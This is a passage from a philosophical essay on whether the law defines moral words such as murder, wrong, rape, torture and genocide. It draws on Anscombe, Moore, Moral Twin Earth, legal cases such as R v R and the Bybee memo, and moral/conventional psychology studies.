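If "murder" doesn't mean wrongful killing, it is puzzling that the word so often seems to mean that. Stuchlik sets out three versions of this puzzle and argues that Anscombe can answer them all.

One version concerns blame. Suppose a man sleeps with a woman he has every reason to think he has married, but she is still married to somebody else. He has committed adultery, though he is not to blame for it. Now suppose another man pours his wife a glass of petrol, reasonably believing it is gin, and she dies. We would call this an accident, not a blameless murder. So murder seems to require blame, and if it does, it is natural to think that it also requires wrongdoing.

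Anscombe agreed that a murderer must be guilty of the death. Lightning can be responsible for a death by causing it, but people are also answerable for what they do voluntarily. Someone answerable for a death is guilty of it unless they have an exonerating answer, such as "I was sleepwalking", "I didn't know it was poison" or "I had no duty to save him". "Killing her saved five other people" is not an exonerating answer if she was innocent and her death was the chosen means. That answer might justify the killing, but the killing would still be murder.

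This is the most disputable step in the theory. Anscombe defended it by saying that everyone pictures a murderer as someone willing to have innocent people killed. A critic can accept that picture and still doubt that it settles unusual cases. Ewin imagined someone who killed a child and could prove that the child would have grown up to be another Hitler. He thought people would be uneasy both about calling this murder and about denying that it was.

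Civilian deaths in war raise a different puzzle. A pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that some people who live nearby will die. To decide whether this is murder, we seem to need to know whether the raid was justified, which depends on whether the war is just and whether the raid was worth the deaths. Anscombe accepted this for deaths that nobody intended. She thought that murder has a hard core, the intentional killing of the innocent, and a blurred "penumbra" of unintended killings that show enough indifference to human life to count as well. If a man burns down a house for the insurance money, without caring whether anyone is inside, and someone dies, the killing belongs in the penumbra, though English law would call it manslaughter. She also put Euthyphro's father in the penumbra, for leaving the labourer to die in the ditch.

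Other unintended killings are clearly not murder. In a real English case, a thief named Smith drove off with a police officer clinging to his car and swerved until the officer fell into the traffic and died. Anscombe changed the story so that Smith was rushing a bomb out of town and had no time to explain. In her version, Smith foresees that the officer may die, but the lives he was saving give him a good answer to a charge of murder, one that nobody in the hard core can use.

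The remaining puzzle is that, in disputes about whole kinds of killing, such as executions and the assassination of tyrants, people seem to decide whether the killing is justified before they decide whether to call it murder. Anscombe's solution was the idea of a title to kill, an authority to kill certain people intentionally. A title is identified by who the victim is and how they are related to the killer, not by the benefits of the death. Ancient Roman fathers claimed a title to kill their children. They never really had one, but their claim was of the right kind. By contrast, someone who wants to kill a rich uncle to avoid bankruptcy is claiming that this death would be useful, not that nephews may kill uncles, and usefulness doesn't give anyone a title to kill.

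Anscombe thought that a genuine title to kill comes from civil authority, because people can't live together in peace unless somebody may use force against those who attack others. Rebels against a usurper can also have one, by acting as soldiers of the government there ought to be. But she thought nobody has a title to kill the innocent. She could therefore agree that people arguing about executions must first decide whether the killing is justified, but deny that they may decide this by adding up the benefits.

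By this stage her definition contains a good deal of moral judgement, even in the word "innocent". In *War and Murder* (1961), she explained that people lose their innocence in the relevant sense by engaging in "an objectively unjust proceeding" that their attacker has a right to stop. A farmer who grows wheat that soldiers may eat is still innocent. The only judgement her account leaves out is whether the killing might still be the right thing to do. Stuchlik points out that murder on her view always wrongs the victim, but that it is a further question whether anyone may ever wrong one person to save others. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that doing so is sometimes justified.

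This helps to explain why readers report her view so differently. A blog post, *What is murder?* (2010), gives her central idea as the "unjust killing of humans". That is close if "unjust" means that the killing wrongs the victim, but mistaken if it means impermissible. A commenter replied that a killing that is unjust only because it breaks the killer's vow to God is vow-breaking, not murder. The commenter also took her basic point to be that murder is a moral matter, not a legal one, which leaves out everything she wrote about authority. Her own slogan in *War and Murder*, that murder is "the deliberate killing of the innocent", is too narrow, because she had allowed five years earlier that carelessness about civilian deaths can amount to murder.

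### Description and verdict together

Some philosophers would say that both accounts wrongly try to separate what "murder" describes from what it condemns. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual argument for this view comes from John McDowell and concerns words such as "chaste". If a plain description fixed what "chaste" applied to, an outsider who saw no point in chastity could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought this was impossible, because the new cases resemble the old ones only to someone who grasps why chastity is supposed to matter.

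"Murder" fits this argument fairly well. It would be hard to list in advance every defense that clears a killer, yet people who hear about Smith and the bomb for the first time see at once that he is not a murderer. They seem to rely on a sense of what makes murder so bad. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher and one of Anscombe's targets, would have replied that an attentive outsider could simply notice the similarities between cases.

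Anscombe told of some Germans in New Zealand who were discussing the right to life when an elderly Maori professor interrupted to say that killing was a manly thing to do. She didn't know what limits Maori ethics put on killing, but she was sure it had some. She argued that one could explain to such a man what murder is even if his ethics did not forbid it. McDowell's supporters could agree, as long as the man could imagine caring about the ban.

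On the inseparable view, murder is related to wrongness roughly as red is related to colour. Murder isn't killing with wrongness added, just as red isn't colour with something added. This view avoids Anscombe's complaint about the commandment, because recognizing a killing as murder would itself be a way of recognizing what is wrong with it. But it leaves people with no definition to appeal to when they disagree. If someone doesn't see an abortion or an air raid as murder, no one can point to a list of conditions that it meets.

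### Five killings

The table applies each account to the same cases. "Legal definition" means the law in force where the killing happens.

| Killing | Legal definition | Wrongful killing | Anscombe's account | Inseparable thick word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers massacre villagers, as their state's own law allows | Not murder | Murder | Murder | Murder |
| The state executes an innocent man after a fair trial | Not murder | Depends on whether the facts or the evidence make an act wrong | An injustice, but probably not murder | Probably not murder |
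| A private person kills an attacker in self-defence | Not murder, if the force was reasonable | Not murder, if justified | Not murder if the aim was only to stop the attack | Not murder |
| A doctor kills a suffering patient who asks to die, where this is legal | Not murder | Murder only if it is wrong | Murder | Disputed |
| A doctor does the same in England, where it is illegal | Murder | Murder only if it is wrong, and breaking the law may help to make it wrong | Murder | Disputed |

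The massacre is the clearest case against the legal definition. Anyone who defines murder as unlawful killing must either say that the villagers' relatives are using the wrong word or appeal to some other law that the soldiers broke. Anscombe thought that a Nazi who massacred a village was too plainly an enemy of the human race to plead that he had obeyed his government. The other accounts support her conclusion, although the inseparable view gives us little to say to a soldier who sincerely sees nothing murderous in the massacre.

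The mistaken execution is a harder case. The man is innocent and the state kills him on purpose, so his executioners are murderers if murder is simply "intentionally killing the innocent". Under Anscombe's full theory, they probably aren't. She held that the state acts unjustly if the condemned man can truthfully say that he did not deserve it. But murder requires guilt, and officials who reasonably believed the evidence seem no guiltier than the man who mistook petrol for gin, though that man didn't know he was killing anyone. If the judge knew that the prisoner was innocent and hanged him to calm a riot, it would be murder in the hard core, even if every legal procedure was followed. Defenders of the wrongful-killing account must first decide whether an act can be wrong when everybody involved behaved well. If it can, a killing can be murder even though nobody involved is a murderer.

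Anscombe's account fits ordinary opinion worst on self-defence. She wrote that "to aim at killing, even when one is defending oneself, is murderous", and she was dismayed that a court had acquitted a man who set a lethal booby trap for a thief. Many people would share her view of the booby trap, but few would say that a woman who shoots an attacker in the chest is a murderer if she means to kill him and not if she means only to stop him. Someone could drop this part of the theory and keep the rest by granting private people a right to kill those who are attacking them. An attacker isn't innocent in Anscombe's sense, so this wouldn't change the hard core of her account.

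Her verdict on mercy killing is harder to drop. The patient is innocent and the doctor intends the death, so it looks like a hard-core case. Defenders of euthanasia have to show that the patient's request, or the fact that death is no longer bad for the patient, makes the killing different in kind. Otherwise they have to say that some murders are justified, which Anscombe's account allows but hardly any of them would want to say. The wrongful-killing account lets them say that it isn't murder. Their opponents can use the same account to say that it is, so the word doesn't help settle the dispute.

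The two mercy killings also show what difference the law makes, because the doctor's act and the patient's wishes are the same in both. In England, the CPS says that its guidance on such cases does not decriminalize murder, and acting out of mercy is no defence. On Anscombe's account, crossing a border doesn't change whether the killing is murder. On the wrongful-killing account it might, if doctors have a moral duty to obey the law. A doctor in London could then be a murderer, and a doctor in Amsterdam not, only because the first broke the law. That seems to be the wrong kind of reason. If the London doctor's only fault is disobedience, the legislator has a complaint but the patient does not, which makes the case like that of the man who broke his vow.

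## What would follow if the law did fix the meaning?

The definition thesis is easier to test than most theories of meaning because it has consequences for things people say all the time. If the law fixes what a moral word means, then some complaints about laws are self-contradictory, people in different countries can't disagree about some moral questions, and a legislature can change whether a dead man did wrong. Each of these consequences is the basis for an argument against the thesis, and a fourth argument comes from Moore's open-question argument.

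### Criticizing a law

Until 1967, English law made sex between men a crime, and critics complained that it punished people who had done nothing wrong. Their complaint gives an argument against the general form of the thesis:

1. If "wrong" means "forbidden by law", then "this law forbids something that isn't wrong" means "this law forbids something that no law forbids".
2. The second sentence is an obvious contradiction.
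3. The first sentence isn't. Plenty of people have believed it about one law or another, and everyone else understood them.
4. So "wrong" doesn't mean "forbidden by law".

The argument holds whether or not the critics were right. A government committee recommended reform in 1957, and Parliament took ten years to act on it. In that time, supporters of the old law argued that sex between men was sinful, unnatural or bad for the young. If "wrong" meant "forbidden", they could have proved it was wrong just by citing the statute.

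A defender might say that the critics had some other law in mind, such as God's, but an atheist could make the same complaint. A better reply is that by "wrong" the critics meant "forbidden by the law there ought to be", but the defender then has to explain "ought". If it means "is required by law", the complaint is a contradiction again. If it means something else, the law doesn't define every moral word.

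The argument is weaker against the local form. Someone who thinks the law defines "murder" can still criticize the law of murder by saying that some murders aren't wrong. To refute the local form, a critic has to find people who refuse to call something murder even though the law does. For example, the son of a man who smothered his dying wife might say, "They convicted him of murder, but it wasn't murder." Most people would understand him, and many would agree. Hardly anyone talks this way about smuggling. A peasant who smuggled salt and hated the salt tax would have said there was nothing wrong with smuggling, rather than deny that he was a smuggler.

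### Arguing across a border

In 1979, Sweden banned parents from smacking their children, but Texas allows it. Suppose a Swede tells a Texan that smacking is wrong, and the Texan says it isn't.

1. If "wrong" means "forbidden by law", the Swede means that Swedish law forbids smacking, and the Texan means that Texan law doesn't.
2. Both claims are true, so the Swede and the Texan don't disagree.
3. But they do disagree.
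4. So "wrong" doesn't mean "forbidden by law".

Saying that they both mean the law where the child lives doesn't help, because they would then agree about every child in Sweden and every child in Texas and have even less to argue about.

Hare published a similar argument in 1952. He imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and finds that they share his word "good". The missionary uses it to praise people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals use it to praise people who collect a lot of scalps. Hare pointed out that if the cannibals' word meant something like "productive of maximum scalps", they could agree with everything the missionary said. Since they don't agree with him, Hare concluded that "good" means the same to both sides, and that its meaning lies in the attitude it expresses. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and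 Evaluative Terms*, object to the stereotypes in Hare's story but treat it as the model for a family of arguments.

A later version starts from Putnam's thought experiment about a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call this liquid "water", but most philosophers accept that their word refers to something else, so a visitor who says "that isn't water" isn't contradicting them. In the early 1990s the American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked what would happen if moral words worked the same way. On their Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" to guide and judge conduct, as we do, but a different natural property governs how they apply the words. People on Earth might, for example, call an act right when it does the most good overall, and people on Twin Earth when it respects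 certain duties. Horgan and Timmons thought it obvious that a visitor who argued with the locals about breaking a promise would really be disagreeing with them, so they concluded that moral words don't work like "water".

They were arguing against the philosopher Richard Boyd, who held that a moral word refers to whatever natural property regulates its use. The definition thesis replaces that property with statute law, so the same objection applies.

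Some of the critics whom *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses answer the objection by accepting that the two planets don't disagree, whatever our intuitions are. A defender of the definition thesis could say the same about the Swede and the Texan. On this view they are like two people on the telephone, one saying "it's raining" in Stockholm and the other saying "it isn't" in Dallas. But the people on the telephone would stop arguing once they realized they were talking about different cities, whereas the Swede and the Texan kept arguing even though they knew from the start that their laws differed.

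Another reply is that people can disagree even if they mean different things by their words. Geirsson defends this possibility in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, and Plunkett and Sundell explain how it could happen. Two judges at a village show may agree about the exact size of a vegetable and still argue about whether it is a courgette or a marrow, because the answer decides which prize it can win. They are arguing about how to use the words, which Plunkett and Sundell call a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker uses the word in the way they favour and tries to get the other to follow, without openly discussing the word. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson suggested something similar in 1938, when he described people pressing each other to change what an emotionally charged word describes.

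Plunkett and Sundell don't claim that every moral dispute is like this, only that we can't infer from people's disagreement alone that they mean the same thing. I think the border argument makes that inference in its second step.

 

Suppose that reply is right, so that the Swede means "forbidden in Sweden" by "wrong", the Texan means "forbidden in Texas", and they are negotiating over which acts to call wrong. They still can't settle this by consulting the statutes, because they already know what the statutes forbid. They will have to talk about whether smacking frightens children, whether it works, and what parents are entitled to do. So the border argument doesn't refute the general form, but the best answer to it removes what made the thesis attractive, which was that a ban could end an argument about ethics.

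The argument fails for some words. A second marriage may be bigamy in Paris but not in Dakar, since Senegal allows polygamy. Once a French lawyer and a Senegalese lawyer know this, they have nothing left to dispute about the word "bigamy", though they may still argue about polygamy.

### Repealing the ban

Suppose a country repeals a ban that people used to break.

1. If "wrong" means "forbidden by law", then after the repeal it is no longer true that those people did wrong.
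2. A repeal can't change whether people did wrong years earlier.
3. So "wrong" doesn't mean "forbidden by law".

The second premise is plausible, and psychologists can test how far people accept ideas like it by asking them to imagine that a rule has changed. But the first premise is imprecise. Someone who thinks the law fixes the meaning can say that "wrong" means "forbidden when and where the person did it", so a repeal doesn't change whether past acts were wrong. People already use words defined by law this way. A peasant who smuggled salt into Maine in 1789 was a smuggler, and he was still a former smuggler after the National Assembly abolished the tax.

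Adding a date creates a different problem. Britain's ban on the slave trade took effect on 1 May 1807. On the dated version of the thesis, a captain who left Liverpool that April to buy slaves did nothing wrong, while one who left in June did. William Wilberforce had been telling the House of Commons since 1789 that the trade was wrong, and he would have been mistaken until the ban. This objection is serious, but it repeats the argument from criticism. Wilberforce was saying that the law allowed something wrong, which would be a contradiction if the thesis were true. The argument from repeal therefore adds little to the argument from criticism, and it does not count against the local form for words like "smuggling".

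### "It's forbidden, but is it wrong?"

Moore thought that nobody could define "good". Suppose someone proposes that it means "pleasant". People can agree that an experience was pleasant and still ask whether it was good. If the two words meant the same, they would only be asking whether the pleasant experience was pleasant. Applied to "wrong", the argument is:

1. If "wrong" meant "forbidden by law", nobody who understood both expressions could know that an act was forbidden and still wonder whether it was wrong.
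2. People who understand both expressions often wonder this.
3. So "wrong" doesn't mean "forbidden by law".

A driver at a red light with no other car in sight may know what the law requires and still wonder whether it would be wrong to go.

One objection to the first premise comes from the paradox of analysis. A correct analysis of a word can be informative, even though it seems that anyone who understands the word should already know the analysis. Children recognize circles for years before a teacher tells them that a circle consists of all the points in a plane at a fixed distance from a centre, and a careful child might doubt that definition. So a question can seem open even when the definition is right.

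This weakens Moore's argument against complicated definitions more than it helps the definition thesis. The child's doubt disappears after some work with a pair of compasses, but doubts about whether forbidden acts are wrong don't disappear with study. Judges know more law than almost anyone, yet some sentence people under statutes they consider unjust. Ordinary speakers are also unlikely to have overlooked an analysis as simple as "forbidden by law."

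Another objection is that wrongness could be the same thing as being forbidden, even though the words differ in meaning. Similarly, water was always H2O, even when people could wonder whether it was.

Moore's argument can't rule out that being wrong and being forbidden by law are the same property. But anyone who makes this objection has given up the definition thesis, which is about meaning, and is now claiming a discovery about wrongness, which needs evidence. Chemists had evidence of what water is because they could split it into two gases and make it again from them. The evidence about wrongness points the other way. A single forbidden act that isn't wrong would refute the identity, and people of every political view think they can name one.

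So the argument from criticism and Moore's question are both still good objections to the general form. The local form may be true of one word and false of another. For example, "The law forbids this as bigamy, but is it bigamy?" has an obvious answer, but "The law doesn't count this as rape, but is it rape?" was a serious question in England for many years.

### Rape within marriage

Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century chief justice, wrote that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because by marrying him she had given consent she could not take back. His book came out in 1736, sixty years after he died, and English courts treated the passage as law until the 1990s.

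They made exceptions. Casemine's *R v. R*, a summary of the case that ended the exemption, lists several. A wife's consent lapsed if a court ordered the couple to live apart or granted a provisional divorce, or if the couple signed a formal separation agreement. In 1954 a judge held that a husband who forced his wife to have sex could be guilty of assault but not of rape.

Parliament defined rape by statute in 1976 as "unlawful" sexual intercourse with a woman who does not consent. Like the phrase "unlawful killing", this definition didn't specify what made the intercourse unlawful. Some lawyers argued that "unlawful" meant "outside marriage", and that the Act had therefore preserved Hale's rule. In *Regina v J*, a Crown Court judge agreed with them and threw out a charge against a husband who was living apart from his wife.

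The case that reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, began in November 1989. A man from Leicester broke into the house where his estranged wife was living with her parents and tried to rape her. His lawyers relied on Hale and on the word "unlawful". The Lords rejected both arguments in October 1991, holding that "unlawful" added nothing to the definition. If it had meant "outside marriage", the Act would have abolished the exceptions that judges had already made, since the wives in those cases were still married.

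In *R v R* (1991), the House of Lords considered the question "Is a husband criminally liable for raping his wife?" If "rape" just meant what the law forbids as rape, the question would be trivial, because anyone who commits a crime is liable for it. A defender of that view could reply that the judges were using "raping" as shorthand for "having intercourse without consent". That is probably right, but then the word already had a sense that didn't depend on their answer.

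Other people used the word in that sense too. According to a judgment on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, a woman ran to her neighbours in tears in September 1990 and phoned the police to say she had been raped at knifepoint. She was talking about her husband, not predicting how the House of Lords would rule thirteen months later. Newcastle University's *Why did the case of R v R have to wait until 1991?* (2022) refers to at least twenty years of pressure for reform before the ruling. Reformers could say that the law let husbands rape their wives. If the law had fixed the meaning of "rape", that complaint would have been false by definition.

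Parliament removed the word "unlawful" from the definition in 1994. The Leicester husband meanwhile complained to Strasbourg that the courts had punished him for something that wasn't a crime when he did it, which Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before they reached the court, described his conduct as "the attempted rape of his wife" and recorded his claim that it had not been an offence at the time. If the local form were right, that description would contradict his claim. One dissenting opinion, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, accepted the claim but stressed that this did not condone what he had done.

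The husband lost at the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of C.R. v. the United Kingdom* (1995). The judges thought he could reasonably have foreseen the change in the law, and added that the "essentially debasing character of rape" was manifest. Someone who cares about fair warning in criminal law might side with the dissenter. But both sides could condemn the act while disagreeing about whether the law had forbidden it.

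### The torture memorandum

In August 2002 Jay Bybee, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the United States government on what the law permits, signed a memorandum for the White House about interrogation. A federal statute defines torture as an act by an official that is "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a prisoner. According to the memorandum, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), physical pain was severe enough only if it matched the pain of a serious injury, such as "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". On this reading, treatment could be cruel, inhuman or degrading without being torture.

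Bybee took this threshold from statutes on health benefits, which list severe pain among the symptoms of a medical emergency. In his lecture *Torture and Positive Law*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2004) found this reasoning poor. He objected that the statutes define an emergency, not severe pain. They also concern conditions that may lead to organ damage if untreated, whereas Bybee required pain like that of the damage itself.

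Waldron also questioned why anyone needed such a precise line. A taxpayer has a legitimate interest in knowing exactly how much to deduct, but a husband has no legitimate interest in knowing exactly how hard he can push his wife before it counts as domestic violence. He thought interrogators who asked how much pain they could inflict were more like the husband.

Defenders of the definition thesis can accept all of this. A memorandum isn't a statute, so they can say that Bybee misread the law and therefore got the meaning of "torture" wrong. Their thesis is harder to defend if Congress itself enacts Bybee's threshold. On the local form, an interrogator who beat a prisoner without reaching that threshold would then not be torturing him, and nobody could truthfully say that Congress had legalized torture. The journalist Anthony Lewis called his 2004 article on the affair "Making Torture Legal".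 Readers understood the title, though on the local form it describes something impossible.

The government withdrew the memorandum in June 2004, after it leaked to the press. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004) replaced it that December and dropped the comparison with organ failure. The office's lawyers also distinguished the legal sense of torture from the ordinary one, noting that Congress might have defined the word in a way "that differs from certain colloquial uses of the term". They added in a footnote that none of the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been different under the new standards, so the new definition did not withdraw permission for anything.

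Even without Bybee's threshold, the statute's definition doesn't match the ordinary meaning of "torture". It covers only people acting under colour of law, which roughly means with official authority. A kidnapper who burns his captive with cigarettes to get a ransom doesn't commit torture under the statute, though he commits other crimes. Most people would call the burning torture whether or not he had official authority.

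Some of the arguments about "torture" do look like the negotiations that Plunkett and Sundell describe. In the 1970s the European Court of Human Rights held that five techniques the British had used on suspects in Northern Ireland, including hooding, sleep deprivation and stress positions, were inhuman and degrading but not torture. Waldron quotes one of the judges, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who wanted to save the word for the worst acts. He asked what word would be left for tearing out someone's fingernails if these techniques counted as torture. Bentham had wanted a much broader definition, which covered even a nurse who pinches a child until he puts something down. He wanted the word to be neutral so that people could discuss which uses of torture were justified, instead of assuming that none were. Both men gave reasons for using the word in a certain way, and no statute could have shown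 whose reasons were better.

In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010), Waldron returned to the subject and argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed neither the legal nor the moral status of torture. He admitted that he had said too little in his earlier article about why torture is morally wrong, and he tried to fill that gap. If "wrong" meant "forbidden", there would have been no gap to fill, because he had already shown at length that the law forbade torture.

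### A word that came before the law

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined "genocide" in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), from the Greek for a people and the Latin for killing. He meant a coordinated attempt to destroy a national or ethnic group, whether by killing its members or by destroying its language, religion, institutions and economic life. No law used the word at the time, but Lemkin could still say that the Germans were committing genocide, and his readers could understand him. The prosecutors at Nuremberg used the word in their indictment in 1945, although the tribunal's charter didn't mention it.

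The Genocide Convention, which the United Nations adopted in December 1948, defines genocide as requiring an intention to destroy, in whole or in part, "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such". The General Assembly had included political groups when it condemned genocide in 1946, but the Soviet Union and several other states objected, and the final text left those groups out. The delegates also removed most of what Lemkin had said about destroying a culture, though they kept a ban on forcibly transferring a group's children.

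If the Convention fixed the meaning of "genocide", the delegates couldn't have been mistaken about what to include, and there would have been no genocide before they voted. They evidently thought there had been, since they recognized in the preamble that genocide had inflicted great losses on humanity "at all periods of history".

The Convention has nevertheless changed how people use the word. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians, most of them from the Khmer majority. In 2018 a UN-backed court convicted two of the regime's leaders of genocide, but only for crimes against the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. Many people call the whole catastrophe the Cambodian genocide. Others follow the Convention and call the rest of it crimes against humanity, partly because they want one precise word that governments and courts can share.

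This deference supports the local form more strongly for "genocide" than for "rape" or "torture". But someone who follows the Convention can still say that it should have protected political groups, and a survivor who calls the murder of Cambodian teachers genocide has not necessarily misread the Convention. They may agree about who died, why, and what the Convention covers, and still disagree about whether to call the killings genocide.

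## Do people treat "forbidden" and "wrong" as the same?

Several arguments against the definition thesis depend on what ordinary speakers would say, such as whether they would still call an act wrong if nobody had banned it. Philosophers usually answer such questions from their own intuitions, but since the 1970s psychologists have been asking other people, including young children, who have no views about legal philosophy.

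Nucci and Turiel (1978), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, observed children misbehaving in ten preschools. An earlier conference version, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1976), describes the method. The children were three to five years old, and the researchers worked in pairs. When a child misbehaved, one researcher recorded what happened and the other interviewed a child who had seen it. The researchers counted the witness as treating the act as a moral matter if the witness thought it was wrong whether or not there was a rule about it, and as a matter of convention if the witness thought it was wrong only because of a rule.

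Someone who didn't know the hypothesis also classified the events from written descriptions. Injuries, losses and broken promises went into the moral category, while making a mess or jumping rope indoors went into the conventional one. In the published study, the children's views matched the researchers' classification in 83% of cases.

The children probably didn't learn to tell the two kinds of misbehaviour apart from how angry adults got, because adults in the first four schools reacted about equally strongly to both. One teacher, annoyed with a boy who had drawn on something with a crayon, told him to stay after school and scrub it off with Ajax. The two kinds did differ in who reacted, with adults dealing with nearly all the breaches of convention and a child, usually the victim, reacting to more than four-fifths of the moral ones.

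Judith Smetana (1981) asked preschool children about invented cases, including whether each act would be all right if there were no rule about it. Her examples included a child who throws water at another child and a child who doesn't say grace before a snack (Quintelier and Fessler, *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies*, 2015). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children respond differently to these two kinds of case by their fourth birthday. Later research with several thousand children supports this and suggests that the difference grows with age. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances*, which followed children from two and a half to three and a half, also found that moral and conventional attitudes develop along distinct paths. However, *Pre and Elementary-School Children's Conceptions of Moral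 and Conventional Rules* reports no clear distinction among 72 children.

A child who thinks hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it can't mean by "wrong" that a rule forbids it. Quintelier and Fessler object that children might still be judging by what people around them accept, rather than by anything independent of convention. If there is no rule about saying grace, probably nobody minds if a child doesn't say it. But a child who imagines a school with no rule about throwing water may still imagine teachers who disapprove and classmates who don't want to get wet. If children do judge this way, that would support the view that morality is a kind of custom, but not the view that written rules define moral words, because the children condemned the act even after the researchers had taken the rule away.

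Psychologists also disagree about which acts people will condemn without a rule. Turiel thought these were acts involving harm, injustice or violations of rights. But children in traditional Arab villages in Israel made similar judgments about calling a teacher by his first name, as did Americans about a dinner guest who spits in his glass before drinking from it, even if the host allows it. In a later version of the spitting study, 71% of participants thought that the other guests were worse off, so Turiel's theory may still explain their answers. This disagreement hardly matters for the definition thesis, because if "wrong" means "forbidden", people shouldn't call *any* act wrong once they accept that nothing forbids it.

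### Whipping a drunken sailor

Many psychologists drew the stronger conclusion from this research that people who see an act as a harmful offence will think it wrong whatever the authorities say. Kelly, Stich and colleagues doubted this in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), pointing out that researchers had asked only about playground offences, even when the people answering were psychopathic murderers in prison.

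They put a wider range of cases to 1,635 adults, who took part online without pay. Each person read two versions of a story and said after each whether the act was OK. In one story, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other. The table shows how many people thought each act was OK.

| Act | OK if nobody has prohibited it | OK if someone has prohibited it |
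|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

A prohibition made a large difference in every case. This is a problem for the theory that Kelly and colleagues were criticizing, but it doesn't establish the definition thesis. If "OK" meant "not forbidden", everyone who understood the stories should have accepted the acts that nobody had forbidden and rejected the others. But 85% of people objected to abusing a prisoner even though no authority had forbidden it, and about one in seven thought hitting was OK even when an authority had forbidden it.

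People could also have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the meaning of a word. When Ms Williams spanks the boy against orders, she hurts a child, breaks the law and defies her principal, and a participant may count all three against her. The philosopher Ben Fraser suggested in 2012 that people also treat permission as expert advice. If the army allows instructors to rough up trainees, perhaps the army knows that soldiers need it. On Fraser's account, people use the rule as evidence of whether the harm is necessary, and they apply the same moral principle in both versions.

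Kelly and colleagues also asked about an officer who gives a drunken sailor five lashes. One version is set in 2004 and the other three hundred years earlier, when no law forbade whipping and almost everyone approved of it. Stich, Fessler and Kelly report in *On the Morality of Harm* that about half of participants accepted the old whipping, but only about a tenth accepted the modern one. Fraser thought participants might be assuming that nothing milder would have kept an eighteenth-century lookout sober, when everyone's life could depend on him.

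Quintelier, Fessler and De Smet (2012), in *The case of the drunken sailor*, rewrote the story to rule out this explanation. Both versions were now set in the present, on a ship in international waters with an American crew. The ship flew the flag of a country whose law allowed officers to whip sailors or deprive them of food. In one version whipping was the usual punishment, and in the other it was food deprivation. Participants were still more likely to find whipping acceptable where it was customary. The reasons they gave did not suggest that they were making Fraser's assumption.

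This is good evidence that custom affects moral judgement. But the law was the same on both ships, so it can't explain the difference. If people's judgements about a whipping change while its legality stays the same, "wrong" doesn't mean "illegal" to them. There may also be a moral reason for the difference. A sailor on the first ship knew what he was risking when he got drunk, while a sailor on the second had no reason to expect a whipping.

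Another difficulty is that people may take a question about what is OK as a question about local rules or attitudes. Someone who asks "Is it OK to smoke here?" usually wants to know the rules. Likewise, someone who is asked whether it is OK for an officer to whip a sailor might say yes because people on that ship accept it, even if they don't accept it themselves. An experimenter could avoid this by first asking people whether the crew would approve, then whether they themselves approve.

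Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) gave a different reply to Kelly and colleagues in *The morality of harm*. They argued that when people see a harmful act as an injustice or a violation of someone's rights, they think it is wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say. When they repeated some of the experiments, only 16% of participants condemned the modern whipping but accepted the old one, compared with 41% in the original study. However, Stich and colleagues pointed out that the new samples were only a fifth to a sixth the size of the original ones.

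Stich and colleagues also objected that some rights depend on local law. A fifteen-year-old in New Zealand had a right to a driving licence after passing the test, while one in India did not, and the New Zealand parliament could have taken the right away. If Sousa and colleagues mean only the rights that people regard as universal and inalienable, their theory is close to the claim that people are consistent. Someone who thinks a right holds everywhere and that no authority can remove it would contradict themselves by saying that a king removed it in 1704.

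This dispute is partly about how to describe Turiel's theory, and it is hard to settle. In *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Rosas (2012) noted that a contrast between playgrounds and adult life doesn't explain the results, because Kelly and colleagues found a similar pattern for two schoolyard offences. The order in which people read the stories also affected most of the results, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. But neither side found that people base their moral opinions simply on the rules. Even when Kelly and colleagues asked about slavery in ancient Greece and Rome, where it was a normal part of the social system, only 11% of people said it was OK.

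### When the law changes

Imaginary rules may not affect people much, but researchers have also studied real laws. England stopped treating attempted suicide as a crime in 1961. The criminologist Nigel Walker and the psychologist Michael Argyle reported in 1964 that people who knew about the change condemned attempted suicide about as much as people who thought it was still a crime. Three years later, Walker and the American psychologist Leonard Berkowitz asked students to judge various acts, told some of them what the law was, and asked again. Learning the law changed the students' judgements somewhat, but learning what other students thought changed them more.

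A student who changes her mind after learning about a law may be treating it as evidence about what is wrong, perhaps because she assumes that legislators had a reason for it. Other students' opinions had a stronger effect, even though nobody thinks that "wrong" means "what most students dislike", which suggests that people look for guidance from many sources.

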